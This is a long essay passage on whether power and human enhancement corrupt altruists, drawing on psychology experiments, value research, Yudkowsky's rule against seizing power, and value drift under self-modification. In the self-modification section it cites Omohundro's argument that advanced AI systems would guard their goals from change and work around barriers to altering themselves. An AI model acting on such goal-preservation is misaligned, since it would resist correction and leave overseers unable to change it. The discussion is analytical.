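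Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012 with moral identity, which is how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's self-image. In a laboratory experiment, students could each take up to ten points from a shared pot of 500. Each point improved the student's chance of winning $100, but if the group emptied the pot, nobody could win. Among students who had just written about having power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults had similar results. The researchers suggest that power makes people more alert to moral questions if they have a strong moral identity and less alert if they have a weak one.

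Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a more general version of the idea. People who feel powerful describe their own personalities more consistently and feel more authentic, presumably because they can ignore what others want from them. Glaucon's story of the ring of Gyges expresses a similar view, though he thought everyone was hiding the same selfish character.

If this is right, the corruption claim is false for people like Marta. Power would make her more devoted to her patients. It would make Jethro Knights worse, though he already cares little about others. A movement that wanted enhancement to help humanity could then focus on who is enhanced first.

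But this evidence is no stronger than the evidence that power corrupts, and much of it has the same weakness, which is that a chair or a writing exercise can make people feel powerful without giving them much power. The experiment with the highest stakes suggests otherwise, since honest leaders in Switzerland deteriorated about as fast as dishonest ones. Honesty isn't quite the same as moral identity, so the results don't contradict each other, but the experiment that used real money probably deserves more weight from anyone who expects good character to protect her.

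The Swiss leaders also show that it is hard for people to know which group they belong to. Nearly all of them said that a responsible leader wouldn't take the antisocial option, and most then took it. Marta's sincere belief that she would use power well is therefore weak evidence that she would. Better evidence would be how she has treated people who depended on her, such as junior colleagues or patients too ill to complain.

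### What carries over to enhancement

Almost all the experiments concern power over others, whereas Marta mainly wants capability, and the difference seems to matter. In three surveys, about 1,800 people in Poland and the United States reported how much power they had over others and how much control they had over their own lives. Those with more power over others described themselves as more aggressive or more willing to exploit people. Once the researchers accounted for the two usually going together, the opposite was true of those with more control over their own lives. In the third survey, of 557 employees, top managers had a good deal more of both than junior staff and were about as willing as them to exploit people.

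A better memory and a longer life would give Marta more control over her own life, so these surveys are mildly encouraging. They can't show what causes what, though, and people who exploit others may not admit it to a researcher.

In 2009, Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel distinguished having influence over other people from being free of their influence, and reported that the first reduced stereotyping while the second increased it. Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in many of his papers, which made an independent test especially useful. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* reports one with 295 people. Those with influence over others stereotyped less than those with freedom from influence, but neither group differed clearly from people with no special power, and the effects were much smaller than in the original study.

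How far these findings apply to Marta therefore depends on why power changes people, if it does. If giving orders causes the harm, she can avoid it by not giving any. If the cause is no longer needing other people, as van Kleef and colleagues' results suggest, it is harder to avoid. Someone who never gets ill, learns everything quickly and expects to outlive her friends needs other people much less than we do, even if she never tells anyone what to do. Wealth is perhaps the closest comparison, because it also makes people less dependent on one another. The evidence suggests that this kind of independence needn't make people less helpful, at least within the range of wealth that exists now.

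That range of power is tiny compared with what transhumanists have in mind. A billionaire still needs surgeons, still ages and can still go to prison. The leaders in Bendahan's experiments controlled the pay of one or three people for part of a day, and nobody can extrapolate from that to power over eight billion. Handgraaf's result suggests that the effect of power may not even be linear, since people treated someone with no power differently from someone with a little.

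Extrapolating over time is just as hard. The managers in Foulk's experiment took part for ten workdays, while Marta's extra hundred years would contain about 25,000. If power reduced her concern for her patients by a hundredth of one percent each workday, no experiment on this scale could detect it, but by the end she would have 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 8%, of her concern left. She might also get used to power within a month and be no different afterwards. Both possibilities are consistent with what psychologists have measured so far.

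Enhancement would also change the mind of the person who has power, which no experiment on power has done. The students who sat in the professor's chair had the same kind of brain as the students who sat in front of it. If Marta could remember every patient she had treated, she might find it harder to become indifferent to them, or she might remember so many that each one mattered less to her.

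## Can the wish for power and the wish to help coexist?

Most of the people in those experiments hadn't asked for power, but Marta has. If wanting power tends to crowd out wanting to help, her altruism could weaken before she gains any power. Selection (power-seekers cared less about helping to begin with) and displacement (power starts as a means of helping and becomes the goal) are both claims about wanting power.

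### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts people's values into ten types and arranges them in a circle in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. People can easily pursue neighbouring values together, but values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare, and benevolence, which is concern for the people one sees often. Schwartz (2022) calls the conflict between power and universalism near-universal.

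Schwartz groups power and achievement under "self-enhancement", a term unrelated to technical enhancement. His power values include wealth, authority and a good public image, and somebody who wants to live for 300 years might care about none of them. Marta's wish for greater capability is hard to place, because Schwartz lists "capable" as an achievement value but puts curiosity and choosing one's own goals under self-direction, which is next to universalism on the circle. The circle is therefore mainly evidence about status and power over others.

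*Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) combined 376 samples from 104 countries, covering about 466,000 people. People who gave more weight to power and achievement tended to give less to universalism and benevolence. The correlation averaged −0.56 and was negative in every sample.

The scoring makes that result look worse for Marta than it is. Some people rate every value highly, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from each of their scores. The adjusted scores measure how much people value power compared with other things. If someone's score for one group of values is above her own average, her score for another must be below it. With four groups of values, this arithmetic alone pushes the average correlation between them to about −0.33, whatever people care about. The six correlations in the study average −0.32. So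 the correlation of −0.56 is evidence of some real opposition, but a good part of that correlation comes from the scoring.

Without the subtraction, almost all the correlations were positive, even between opposites. The researchers attributed this to people's habit of giving high ratings to anything that sounds good. That probably explains part of it, but some people may also care a lot about both.

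Even if we take −0.56 at face value, about 16% of people would be above average on both, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. That minority, which includes people like Marta, would still number in the hundreds of millions.

### Strengthening one value at a time

Comparing different people can't show what would happen to one person who came to want power more. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tried to find out by experiment in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009).

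In the first experiment, 175 students ranked 16 values. The researchers then showed some of them a made-up ranking, supposedly the average for their university, which put ambition, success, social power and social recognition at the top. Afterwards everyone ranked 16 other values. Students who had seen the made-up ranking placed the power and achievement values in the new set, such as authority and wealth, about 2.3 places higher than they had placed those in the first set. They placed values such as honesty and social justice about 2.5 places lower. When the made-up ranking favoured helpfulness and equality instead, the reverse happened.

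Nearly all of the drop in the students' rankings was in concern for others, while values such as creativity and obedience hardly moved. Something has to go down in a ranking when something else goes up, but that alone would have spread the drop over all the other values, at about 0.8 places each. The students weren't just copying the made-up ranking either, because it hadn't placed concern for others any lower than values such as creativity and obedience.

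The fifth experiment measured behaviour. The researchers had 112 students memorise and sort words. One group's words included achievement values such as "ambitious", another's included benevolence values such as "helpful", and a third group had only neutral words such as the names of foods. The students then spent five minutes on a word search, and the experimenter said he had run out of money and asked whether they would take part in more research unpaid. Compared with the neutral group, students who had sorted achievement words found more words in the puzzle and volunteered less time, while those who had sorted benevolence words did slightly worse at the puzzle and volunteered more time.

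If this is right, displacement could begin early. Someone who spends her days thinking about how to become more capable would constantly be reminding herself of achievement, and might become less helpful without noticing.

However, the effect is suspiciously big. The two groups differed in the time they volunteered by about two standard deviations, roughly the difference in height between men and women. It is hard to believe that sorting a few words could have such a large effect. Maio and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which reminders of money made people less helpful, but preregistered studies of money reminders have since found little or no effect. Maio and his colleague Tim Kasser replied to a sceptic in RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013) that it makes little sense to question priming in "a general, sweeping way". That's fair, since some kinds of priming are well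 established. Dai's *Priming Behavior* (2023), for example, cites an earlier meta-analysis which found that prompting people with the names of traits affects their impressions of others, though changing an impression is much easier than getting someone to give up an hour of their time.

The experiment also prompted achievement rather than power, and all its effects came within a single session. The first experiment, on rankings, is more believable. It suggests that people treat power and concern for others as competing when they have to rank them. Marta doesn't always have to rank them, because she can want a better memory for her patients' sake, and then her wish for power serves her wish to help.

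### Wanting power as a means

The psychologists Jeremy Frimer and Lawrence Walker (not the philosopher Mark Walker, who hopes for virtuous posthumans) have studied people who seem to want power in this way. They use "agency" for the wish to get ahead through achievement, power or wealth, and "communion" for the wish to benefit others. Dunlop, Walker and Matsuba write that these two motives conflict in most people, and that self-interest usually wins. They think that in a few people one motive serves the other.

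In 2007, Walker and Frimer compared 50 Canadians who had won national awards, for either bravery or long years of volunteering, with 50 similar people who had not. They interviewed everyone about their lives and counted the themes of agency and communion that came up. The award winners' stories contained more of both.

A person can have both motives and keep them apart, like a ruthless banker who coaches children at weekends. In *Why be good?*, Frimer (2011) therefore looked at how the two were connected. Frimer classified each goal people mentioned as agency or communion, and noted whether they wanted it for itself or as a means to something else. In "I ran for mayor so that the town would get a clinic", agency is the means and communion is the end. The roles are reversed in "I built the clinic and it got me elected".

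In the study of famous people, 102 social scientists rated the moral qualities of influential figures from *Time* magazine's lists. The researchers then coded speeches and interviews by the 15 highest-rated and 15 lowest-rated figures. Both groups talked a lot about agency. Frimer says that for most influential people "agency merely begets more agency", but the highly rated figures treated it as a means to benefit others.

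This is decent evidence that someone can want power badly and want it for others. Mandela and Martin Luther King both cared about power. But it is weak evidence of how often people with both motives end up doing good. The raters chose the 15 because they already admired them, so anyone who talked the same way and then became a tyrant would have been in the other group or left out entirely. Aung San Suu Kyi spent years under house arrest for opposing Myanmar's generals, and in 2011 few living politicians had a better moral reputation. In 2019, as the country's civilian leader, she went to The Hague to defend it against the charge of genocide.

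The phrase about agency begetting agency seems to describe displacement, but the study can't establish that either, because it compared different people and didn't follow anyone from the time when power was only a means. The low-rated figures may have wanted power for its own sake all along, which would make them examples of selection.

Public speeches are also a poor guide to private motives. In 2014, Frimer and two colleagues found that people who rated a list of goals claimed to care about themselves and others equally, but when people described their goals in their own words, the goals were mainly about themselves. Participants considered the descriptions more realistic than the ratings. A committee that wanted to know what Marta would do with an enhanced mind should therefore ask her to talk about her plans for an hour, and keep asking what each one is for, rather than give her a questionnaire.

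The way these motives vary with age is somewhat encouraging. Walker and Frimer (2015), in *Developmental Trajectories of Agency and Communion*, interviewed 140 Canadians, from children to people in middle age. At every age, people mostly described agency as their means. The youngest also described it as their main end, but this tendency weakened with age and was gone by middle age. If wanting power usually turned into wanting it for its own sake, we would expect the opposite. But the study compared people of different ages at one time, so the differences may only reflect the periods in which they grew up. Few of the older participants can have had much power, either.

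### McClelland's two kinds of power motive

The psychologist David McClelland drew a similar distinction in the 1970s. He measured people's desire for power by asking them to write stories about pictures and counting how often the characters tried to influence or impress somebody. High scorers with a personal power motive wanted to dominate, and they were more likely to drink heavily, pick fights and collect impressive possessions. Those with a socialised power motive wanted influence for the benefit of a group or an institution. McClelland told the two groups apart partly by self-restraint, which he measured by how often they used the word "not" in their stories.

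In a study of American managers, McClelland and David Burnham found that the good ones, whose staff had high morale, usually wanted power more than they wanted to be liked, and that they had a lot of self-restraint. Managers who mainly wanted to be liked did worse because they kept making exceptions for whoever had complained last. So a boss who won't admit she wants power may be worse than one who enjoys it and controls herself.

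Socialised power is still far from altruism. A colonel who devotes his life to his regiment and wants nothing for himself has a socialised motive, but he may be willing to shell a village. McClelland's good managers benefited their companies and their subordinates, but he didn't ask how they affected anyone else. By his standard, someone who sacrificed patients to produce posthumans might also count as socialised.

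### Who goes after powerful jobs?

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1938 that a planned economy would select against leaders who dislike using power. The people in charge would have to do unpleasant things to others whether they wanted to or not, so those who disliked using power would be about as likely to get the job as "an extremely tender-hearted person" would be to become whipping-master on a slave plantation. A post at Econlib (2015) quotes the passage and concludes that politicians are not, on average, like the rest of us.

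Knight's argument depends on what the job involves, and the evidence suggests he was right about that. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked 662 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with more money for higher numbers. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but honest rolls would total 147 on average, so totals far above that are unlikely to be honest. Students who reported higher totals were more likely to want a government job, as were those who gave less to others in separate games. Among government nurses given the same task, those who reported higher numbers were more often improperly absent from work, so the task does seem to reflect conduct on the job.

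Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) used a similar game with students in Copenhagen and got the opposite result. The students who wanted to work for the government cheated less than those who didn't.

The most likely explanation is that the jobs offer different things. In India, a government post is secure, often pays better than the alternatives and can bring in bribes. In Denmark, bribes are very rare and graduates can usually earn more in private firms. Barfort and colleagues found that the dishonest students cared more about money and preferred the better-paid private jobs. They concluded that higher public salaries would attract more cheats to the Danish civil service.

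Most civil servants don't have much power, and honesty isn't the same as altruism, so neither study tests the selection claim directly. Two other studies come closer. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured people's personalities before they started work and their power at work about 14 years later. Selfish, aggressive and manipulative people had no more power than anyone else. Bullying gained them some power, but being less generous held them back, and the two effects cancelled out.

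Honest people may fare worse in politics. In a 2020 study, 816 Spanish mayors flipped a coin in private to find out whether they would receive a report they had said they wanted. Far more than half said they had won, which suggests that some lied. Mayors who said they had won were also more likely to win the next election. The lie was trivial and voters didn't know about it, but perhaps the same mayors lied about other things.

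So selection varies with what a role offers and how people get it. This matters to anyone planning to enhance people. Suppose a hospital can give ten doctors a far better memory. If the enhanced doctors get to run the hospital and earn triple the pay, the Jethros will apply. If they get the same pay, fifty more patients a week and no seat on any committee, most of the Jethros will look elsewhere. But Jethro would still want the memory, so this works only while he can get something better somewhere else.

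### Keeping the worst people out

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about people with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had such traits, and that people like this may be overrepresented among leaders because they crave power and are good at getting it. They also argue that advanced technology would let such people do even more harm. For example, if Stalin had not aged, he could have stayed in power and prevented the improvements that followed his death.

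They admit that the evidence is weak in places. Historians may look harder for sadism in leaders who killed millions, and political instability or extreme ideology may matter more than a leader's personality. Their main proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that people can't fake. A clever liar can fake answers to a questionnaire, former colleagues may have been charmed or bribed, and brain scans aren't good enough yet.

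Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 people, 50 of them innocent. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing who controls nuclear weapons or, in a case Althaus and Baumann discuss, who becomes the first uploaded mind, but it would be unacceptable for deciding who can be treated for ageing. Governments could also use such a test to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

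Althaus and Baumann think that if people start using genetic enhancement to create extremely intelligent children, they should also avoid embryos with an unusually high genetic risk of dark traits, though the two don't advocate enhancement itself. They warn that a dictator could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness. Their more conventional suggestions include supporting democracy and preventing revolutions, which give ruthless people an opening. They add that choosing leaders by lot would at least keep malevolence among leaders down to its level in the general population. The careers charity 80,000 Hours takes the problem seriously but doesn't put it at the top, listing *Risks from malevolent actors* as "sometimes recommended".

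This kind of screening might well stop Jethro, but it would not stop someone who sincerely cares about others and wrongly believes she should be in charge.

### Yudkowsky on sincere revolutionaries

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that evolution might have made such people common. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Among our ancestors, people who gained power and used it for themselves and their families left more descendants.
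2. Nobody could gain power by announcing this plan, and people aren't very good at lying.
3. So evolution would have favoured people who sincerely believed that the current rulers were wicked and that they themselves would rule for everyone's good.
4. The same people would find power sweet once they had it, and would discover reasons to keep it.

On this account, the young revolutionary is sincere. He has no plan to abuse power, even an unconscious one, and his later actions will surprise him as much as anyone. Unlike the selection claim, this account holds that he really did care, and it explains why corruption might follow.

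Yudkowsky acknowledges that some people will call this a just-so story, and it is one in that nobody has tested it. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to resist anyone who tries to dominate them, which makes the first step less certain. But his practical conclusion depends only on the claim that people who feel sure they should have power are often wrong. There are plenty of reasons besides the evolutionary story to believe that, including how badly the leaders in the Swiss pay experiment lived up to their own standards.

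*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a rule: "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe." This sounds paradoxical, because someone who cares about the tribe should seize power if doing so really would be good for it. Yudkowsky answers that we can act only on what seems good to us, and that our brains are "corrupted hardware" for making judgments about seizing power.

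Suppose that a hundred people are each certain that everyone would be better off if they rigged an election and took over. Thirty are right, and each would do 10 units of good. The other seventy would each do 10 units of harm. If all of them act on their certainty, the result is a net loss of 400 units. If all of them follow a rule against seizing power this way, the result is zero. The thirty can't exempt themselves from the rule, because the other seventy are just as certain.

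So the rule is justified by its consequences, even though it tells people not to calculate them case by case. Yudkowsky doesn't think it would apply to a well-designed AI, which wouldn't have inherited the human weakness for power. It would apply to enhanced humans for as long as they kept the parts of their minds that cause this weakness, since greater intelligence alone would presumably make them better at finding excuses.

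### If good people refuse

One objection is that if everyone with a conscience stays out of politics, unscrupulous people will hold power instead. Plato's Socrates says that the worst penalty for refusing to rule is to be ruled by someone worse.

The blogger acotra points out in *Does power corrupt?* that if power corrupts, good people should avoid it. If the problem is instead selection, meaning that bad people tend to seek power, good people should seek it too, to balance them out. Her example of selection is Sam Bankman-Fried, who set out to get rich so he could give the money away, built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for defrauding its customers. She thinks having billions didn't change him. She tends to suspect that selection is the more robust pattern, and that many people who sought power to do good turned out fine.

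A reader replied that selection can also be a reason to doubt oneself. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 10% chance that she is the sort of person who would misuse power. If such people are four times as likely as others to get power, then the chance that she is one of them, given that she gets it, is 31%. If they are nine times as likely, it is 50%. She should base her decision on these figures, not the 10%, because what she would have done with power she never got makes no difference.

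This doesn't always mean that she should refuse. Suppose the hospital needs a new director, and whoever gets the job if she doesn't stand has a 50% chance of misusing it. If her own chance of misusing it is 31%, she should stand, and if it is 50%, her decision makes no difference to the patients. The objection is therefore a good one when somebody will have the power anyway.

The argument that someone else will take the power you refuse is much weaker when that power doesn't exist yet. If Marta gives up a plan to put every hospital in the country under one director, there may never be such a director. Yudkowsky praises George Washington for refusing a crown, and nobody else became king. He also thinks we should admire, even more than good rulers, people who find ways to check power.

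The objection doesn't refute his rule in any case, because the rule forbids cheating, and Marta can stand for director without cheating. The rule hurts her chances only when her rival cheats and she could win by doing the same. Sometimes the rival will be the worse director, and patients will suffer because she refused to cheat. But he may well think the same of her. She can still expose him, go to court or get the staff to walk out, without anyone having to trust her with the job.

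## Would altruistic aims survive repeated self-modification and competition?

Running a hospital would give Marta power without altering her brain, but enhancement could change the mind that holds her aims. If she enhances herself fifty times, she can only hope that the powerful person who results still cares about patients.

### Why an altruist would guard her aims

Marta has a good reason to make sure of it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change unless their designers prevented it. The reasoning isn't specific to machines:

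1. An agent with a goal chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. If its goal changed, its future self would choose whatever served the new goal.
3. Those choices would usually serve the old goal badly.
4. So the agent, judging by the goal it has now, has a reason to prevent the change.

In a talk to the World Transhumanist Association that year, whose transcript he posted alongside *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro imagined a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a book-loving machine and gives it the goal of burning books. By the machine's present standards, this is worse than breaking down, because a broken machine would not burn books. Marta would presumably feel the same about a procedure that made her enjoy her patients' suffering.

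The argument applies equally to aims that aren't altruistic. Jethro Knights would guard his ranking just as carefully as an altruist would, so if people could protect their aims perfectly, enhancement would preserve whatever aims they already had.

Omohundro also describes three exceptions. Two are technical oddities, but the third could matter a lot to an altruist. A threat to retaliate isn't credible if carrying it out would do the agent more harm than good, so an agent might deliberately make itself vengeful and let its rivals see that it had. Marta might do this to protect her patients from people like Jethro. She would be changing her aims to serve her original ones, and her patients would then depend on a vindictive doctor.

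Humans may not be able to protect their aims as well as Omohundro's ideal agent can. That agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and it can store copies of this function and check them for errors. People have nothing like that in their heads, and Omohundro himself says that we aren't rational in this sense and that our minds have parts with different goals, which take control at different times. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that human values are also complex and hard to specify. Marta could write down "help my patients" and keep the note in a safe, but a later Marta couldn't tell from it what to do about a patient who refuses treatment.

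Much of her concern is also physical. Her stomach tightens when a child cries, and she sleeps badly after a mistake. Suppose she removes her need for sleep and steadies her pulse. She would still sincerely say that she wants to help her patients. But she might be slower to get out of her chair when one of them called, or she might be calmer and more useful. No one could tell which had happened by checking her stated aims.

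Vague aims can change through reasoning too. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who defended Istvan's novel) imagines a series of changes to himself in which every version thinks he is becoming a better person. He starts by making himself care more about other people. The new version, being more altruistic, extends his concern to animals. Later versions extend it to all living things and then, finding no clear boundary, to everything that exists. The last version notices that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life.

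### Gandhi's pills

The Rationalist blogger Scott Alexander gives a simpler example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then somebody offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very peaceful, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he takes the pill. Then he gets the same offer again.

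Gandhi might decide to stop at five pills, because he is sure that he would keep to his ideals with 95% of his original reluctance. But 95%-Gandhi will decide about the sixth, and he cares slightly less about non-violence and would be content with 90%. Then 90%-Gandhi would be content with 85%. If every version is willing to lose another five points, after twenty rounds Gandhi has a hundred million dollars and no objection to murder, even though no version made a decision that he thought was bad.

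The original Gandhi makes a mistake if he compares taking no pills with taking five. If nothing will stop him at five, he is choosing between none and a hundred, and he should refuse the first pill. That seems unfortunate, because five pills would do little harm and pay for a lot of good.

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit to a limit before he takes the first pill. He could swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how an arbitrary point can become important because everybody treats it as the dividing line. Gandhi has to set the limit early because 95%-Gandhi would prefer to set it at 90%. Breaking it must also mean losing something he values more than the payment for the next pill.

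Marta's position is harder because her upgrades don't come labeled with the concern she would lose, so she has to measure it, and because small losses accumulate. Suppose each upgrade removes 2% of her remaining concern for patients, and she rejects any that removes more than 5% compared with the previous version of herself. She accepts all fifty and keeps 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of her original concern. If she had compared each version with the original, she would have rejected the third upgrade. So the hospital should keep records of how the original Marta treated people and judge every later version against them.

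The other difficulty is that Marta's upgrades, unlike Gandhi's pills, make the person taking them cleverer. Omohundro warns that an intelligent machine would treat any barrier to changing itself as a problem to solve, perhaps by building an assistant to make the changes it couldn't make itself. Once enhanced, Marta could probably talk her friend into giving the possessions back. A fence is therefore safest when several people enforce it and she isn't yet much cleverer than they are.

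### Changes she might be glad of afterwards

Protecting values from change preserves people's mistakes as well as their virtues. Omohundro notes that 200 years ago people generally accepted slavery. A kindly slave owner who had fixed his values permanently in 1800 would still defend it today. Marta therefore shouldn't try to prevent every change in what she cares about. But she needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones, and her own judgment after a change won't help much.

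The philosopher L. A. Paul explains the difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't learn any other way and change the standards by which they judge the experience. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say it's wonderful and that nobody can understand it without trying it, but they are judging by a vampire's standards. As Blackford (2021) recalls in *Destiny and Desire*, Paul asks which preferences should count: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

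Paul suggests deciding partly by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. This is reasonable when the person choosing takes most of the risk. It suits Marta less well, because her patients will suffer if her curiosity leads her to become indifferent to them.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the same problem to argue against radical enhancement. He supports moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. People who went much further might find that experiences they had rightly valued meant much less to them. Even if they were delighted with the result, the decision could have been wrong by the values they had when they made it. Agar worries in particular that people with very long lives would lose their attachment to the people and causes they love now and become extremely afraid of death.

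That fear could directly undermine altruism. Suppose treating an infectious patient carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A doctor with 40 years to live loses about two weeks of expected life by treating him, while one who can expect another 1,000 years loses a year. If the patient is ageless too, he has more to lose as well, so a doctor who cared equally about both of them would be as ready to help as before. But an ageless doctor would be less ready to treat a patient who still ages.

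Blackford finds these predictions speculative, and suggests that the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey's fear of driving may be a personal quirk. He also thinks Agar makes changing one's values sound stranger than it is. People choose to become parents, doctors and soldiers knowing that this will alter what they care about, and most of us value some openness to change. He adds that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the loss of many sexual taboos.

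Blackford grants that nobody can yet observe a radically enhanced person before choosing to become one, the way somebody who wants to be a doctor can observe other doctors. He therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to assess the results and decide whether to continue.

This advice is sensible for side effects that everyone would recognise as bad, such as seizures, but riskier for values, because Gandhi also went step by step and could reassess after every pill. The pauses protect Marta's patients only if someone without the upgrade takes part in the decision.

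### Good people with unfamiliar powers

Marta's aims might also stay the same but no longer guide her reliably. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested in 2018 that human values may be reliable only in circumstances like those in which they developed. Similarly, a machine learning system that works well on familiar data can fail badly on data unlike its training data. If someone gains enormous power quickly, she might get more or less random answers when she applies her values to the questions she now faces.

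For example, Marta is a doctor who has always treated a patient's look of relief as a sign that she has done well. That works when all she can do is set bones and prescribe drugs. If she could rewrite brains, the easiest way to produce the look might be to delete a patient's grief for his wife. She might do it out of the same kindness that made her a good doctor. Protecting her aims from corruption wouldn't prevent this, because she wouldn't have changed.

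Altruists' motives are also already mixed. Wei Dai's *Managing risks while trying to do good* observes that people who sincerely want to help also want status, and that others often reward them for trying before anyone knows the results. An enhanced altruist who preserved all her motives would still want status. With much greater ability, she could launch many more admired projects before the first one visibly failed.

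Bostrom considers a more hopeful approach in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he calls augmentation. He thinks it is very difficult to give good motives to an intelligent system built from scratch. Designers could instead start with a being whose motives are already acceptable, such as a decent person, and increase its intelligence. Marta would be a better candidate than a new machine, because nobody would have to define kindness for her. But Bostrom warns that enhancing a person's intelligence might damage their motives.

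He suggests a precaution for emulated people (detailed computer copies of human minds). A group of them could try each upgrade on a few members while the rest look for ill effects before it spreads. This is better than Gandhi's method because the people who judge the change haven't undergone it. The precaution works only while they can still understand and restrain the upgraded members, and it takes time.

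In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) is more doubtful. Because of the "internal conflicts in human nature", he urges caution about the hope that greater-than-human intelligence will be benevolent towards humans if it comes from enhanced human brains. He believes compassion is part of human nature and expects that the most intelligent will probably provide for everybody else. But he cites Lord Acton and laboratory studies as evidence that power makes people worse at noticing how others feel.

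The laboratory evidence is weaker than Hibbard supposes, because the best-known experiments on power have replicated poorly. His better argument is that people can correct most bad political decisions but probably could not correct a bad decision about minds far more capable than their own. Even a small chance that an enhanced person would turn out badly is serious if nobody could stop her.

### What competition rewards

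Even if all these precautions work and everyone keeps their original aims, altruism could still become rare. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argues that unchecked evolution might eliminate much of what makes life worth living, such as humour, love, art and friendship. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants or copies, so beings who spend time and resources on things that don't help them multiply will gradually become a smaller share of the population. Help for strangers who can never repay it has the same disadvantage.

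Two hypothetical lineages of enhanced people, the Givers and the Keepers, start out equally rich and each earn 5% a year on their wealth. The Keepers reinvest all their earnings, while the Givers spend a fifth of theirs on strangers, so the Givers' wealth grows by 4% a year.

| Years | Givers' wealth | Keepers' wealth | Givers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 51 | 132 | 28% |
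| 300 | 129,000 | 2.3 million | 5% |
| 500 | 330 million | 39 billion | 0.8% |

No Giver becomes less generous during these 500 years. A large initial majority of the wealth would only delay the result. If the Givers began with 99% of the wealth, the Keepers would overtake them after about 480 years.

Minds that can copy themselves could go through the same process much faster. If the Keepers doubled their numbers every 10 days and the Givers every 11, the Givers would fall from half the population to about 9% in one year.

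A shrinking share isn't always a disaster. After a century, the Givers in the table are spending 51 times as much on strangers as they did at first, and the strangers may not mind that the Keepers are even richer. The share matters for anything in fixed supply, such as land, energy from the sun or the final say over a decision. If the lineages divide 1,000 units of land in proportion to their wealth, the Givers have 500 at the start, about 280 after a century and 8 after five centuries. By then they might have little land left for themselves, let alone for anyone they want to help.

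Competition could also start well before anyone has descendants. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard describes a loop in which wealth buys intelligence and intelligence brings more wealth. A doctor who waits six months after each upgrade so colleagues can check her motives would fall behind a rival who doesn't wait. The precautions that protect altruism slow people down, and those who care least about staying kind will find them easiest to skip.

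The Givers could respond by copying the Keepers for now and helping people later. A lineage that reinvests everything grows just as fast whatever it plans to do with the money, so selection doesn't disfavor altruists who are patient enough. But this is Marta's plan to grow first and help later, extended over centuries, and it has all the same dangers. The competition would also have to end at some point, or the first generation that starts to help will begin to lose.

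Kindness can also be a competitive advantage. In his talk, Omohundro describes several ways cooperation evolves. People return favours, groups that work together can beat groups that don't, and a firefighter who rescues a stranger gains status because the rescue is so dangerous. He adds that AI systems might be able to show one another their program code to prove how they would behave. If enhanced people could reveal their motives in a similar way, a trustworthy person would find partners more easily than Jethro, who could no longer hide that he regards them as expendable.

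This makes it less likely that pure selfishness would win. But like More's case for benevolence, it gives nobody a reason to help people who have nothing to offer. A Keeper who never cheated anyone could pass every inspection and still leave the poor to starve. The Givers would gain an advantage only if enough of their partners also cared about the poor and dealt only with others who did.

### A power that could stop the race

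Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This needn't be a dictator; it could be a democratic world government or a shared moral code with effective means of enforcement. He sees it as a remedy because it could change the rules of competition for everybody.

In the example, a singleton could require the Keepers to spend a fifth of their earnings on strangers too. Both lineages would then grow by 4% a year, and the Givers would keep half of the wealth indefinitely. This would stop kindness from being a handicap without the singleton having to make anyone kinder. Under less drastic measures, such as agreements among a few countries, Keepers could avoid the requirement by moving somewhere else.

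However, a singleton must stay stronger than any lineage that might want to break the rules, for as long as the race would otherwise continue. This gives the people in charge extraordinary power over others. If they became cruel or mistaken, no rival state could defeat them or shelter refugees, and if they were ageless, nobody could wait for them to die. Like Lewis's Conditioners, they could also make sure nobody ever wanted to replace them.

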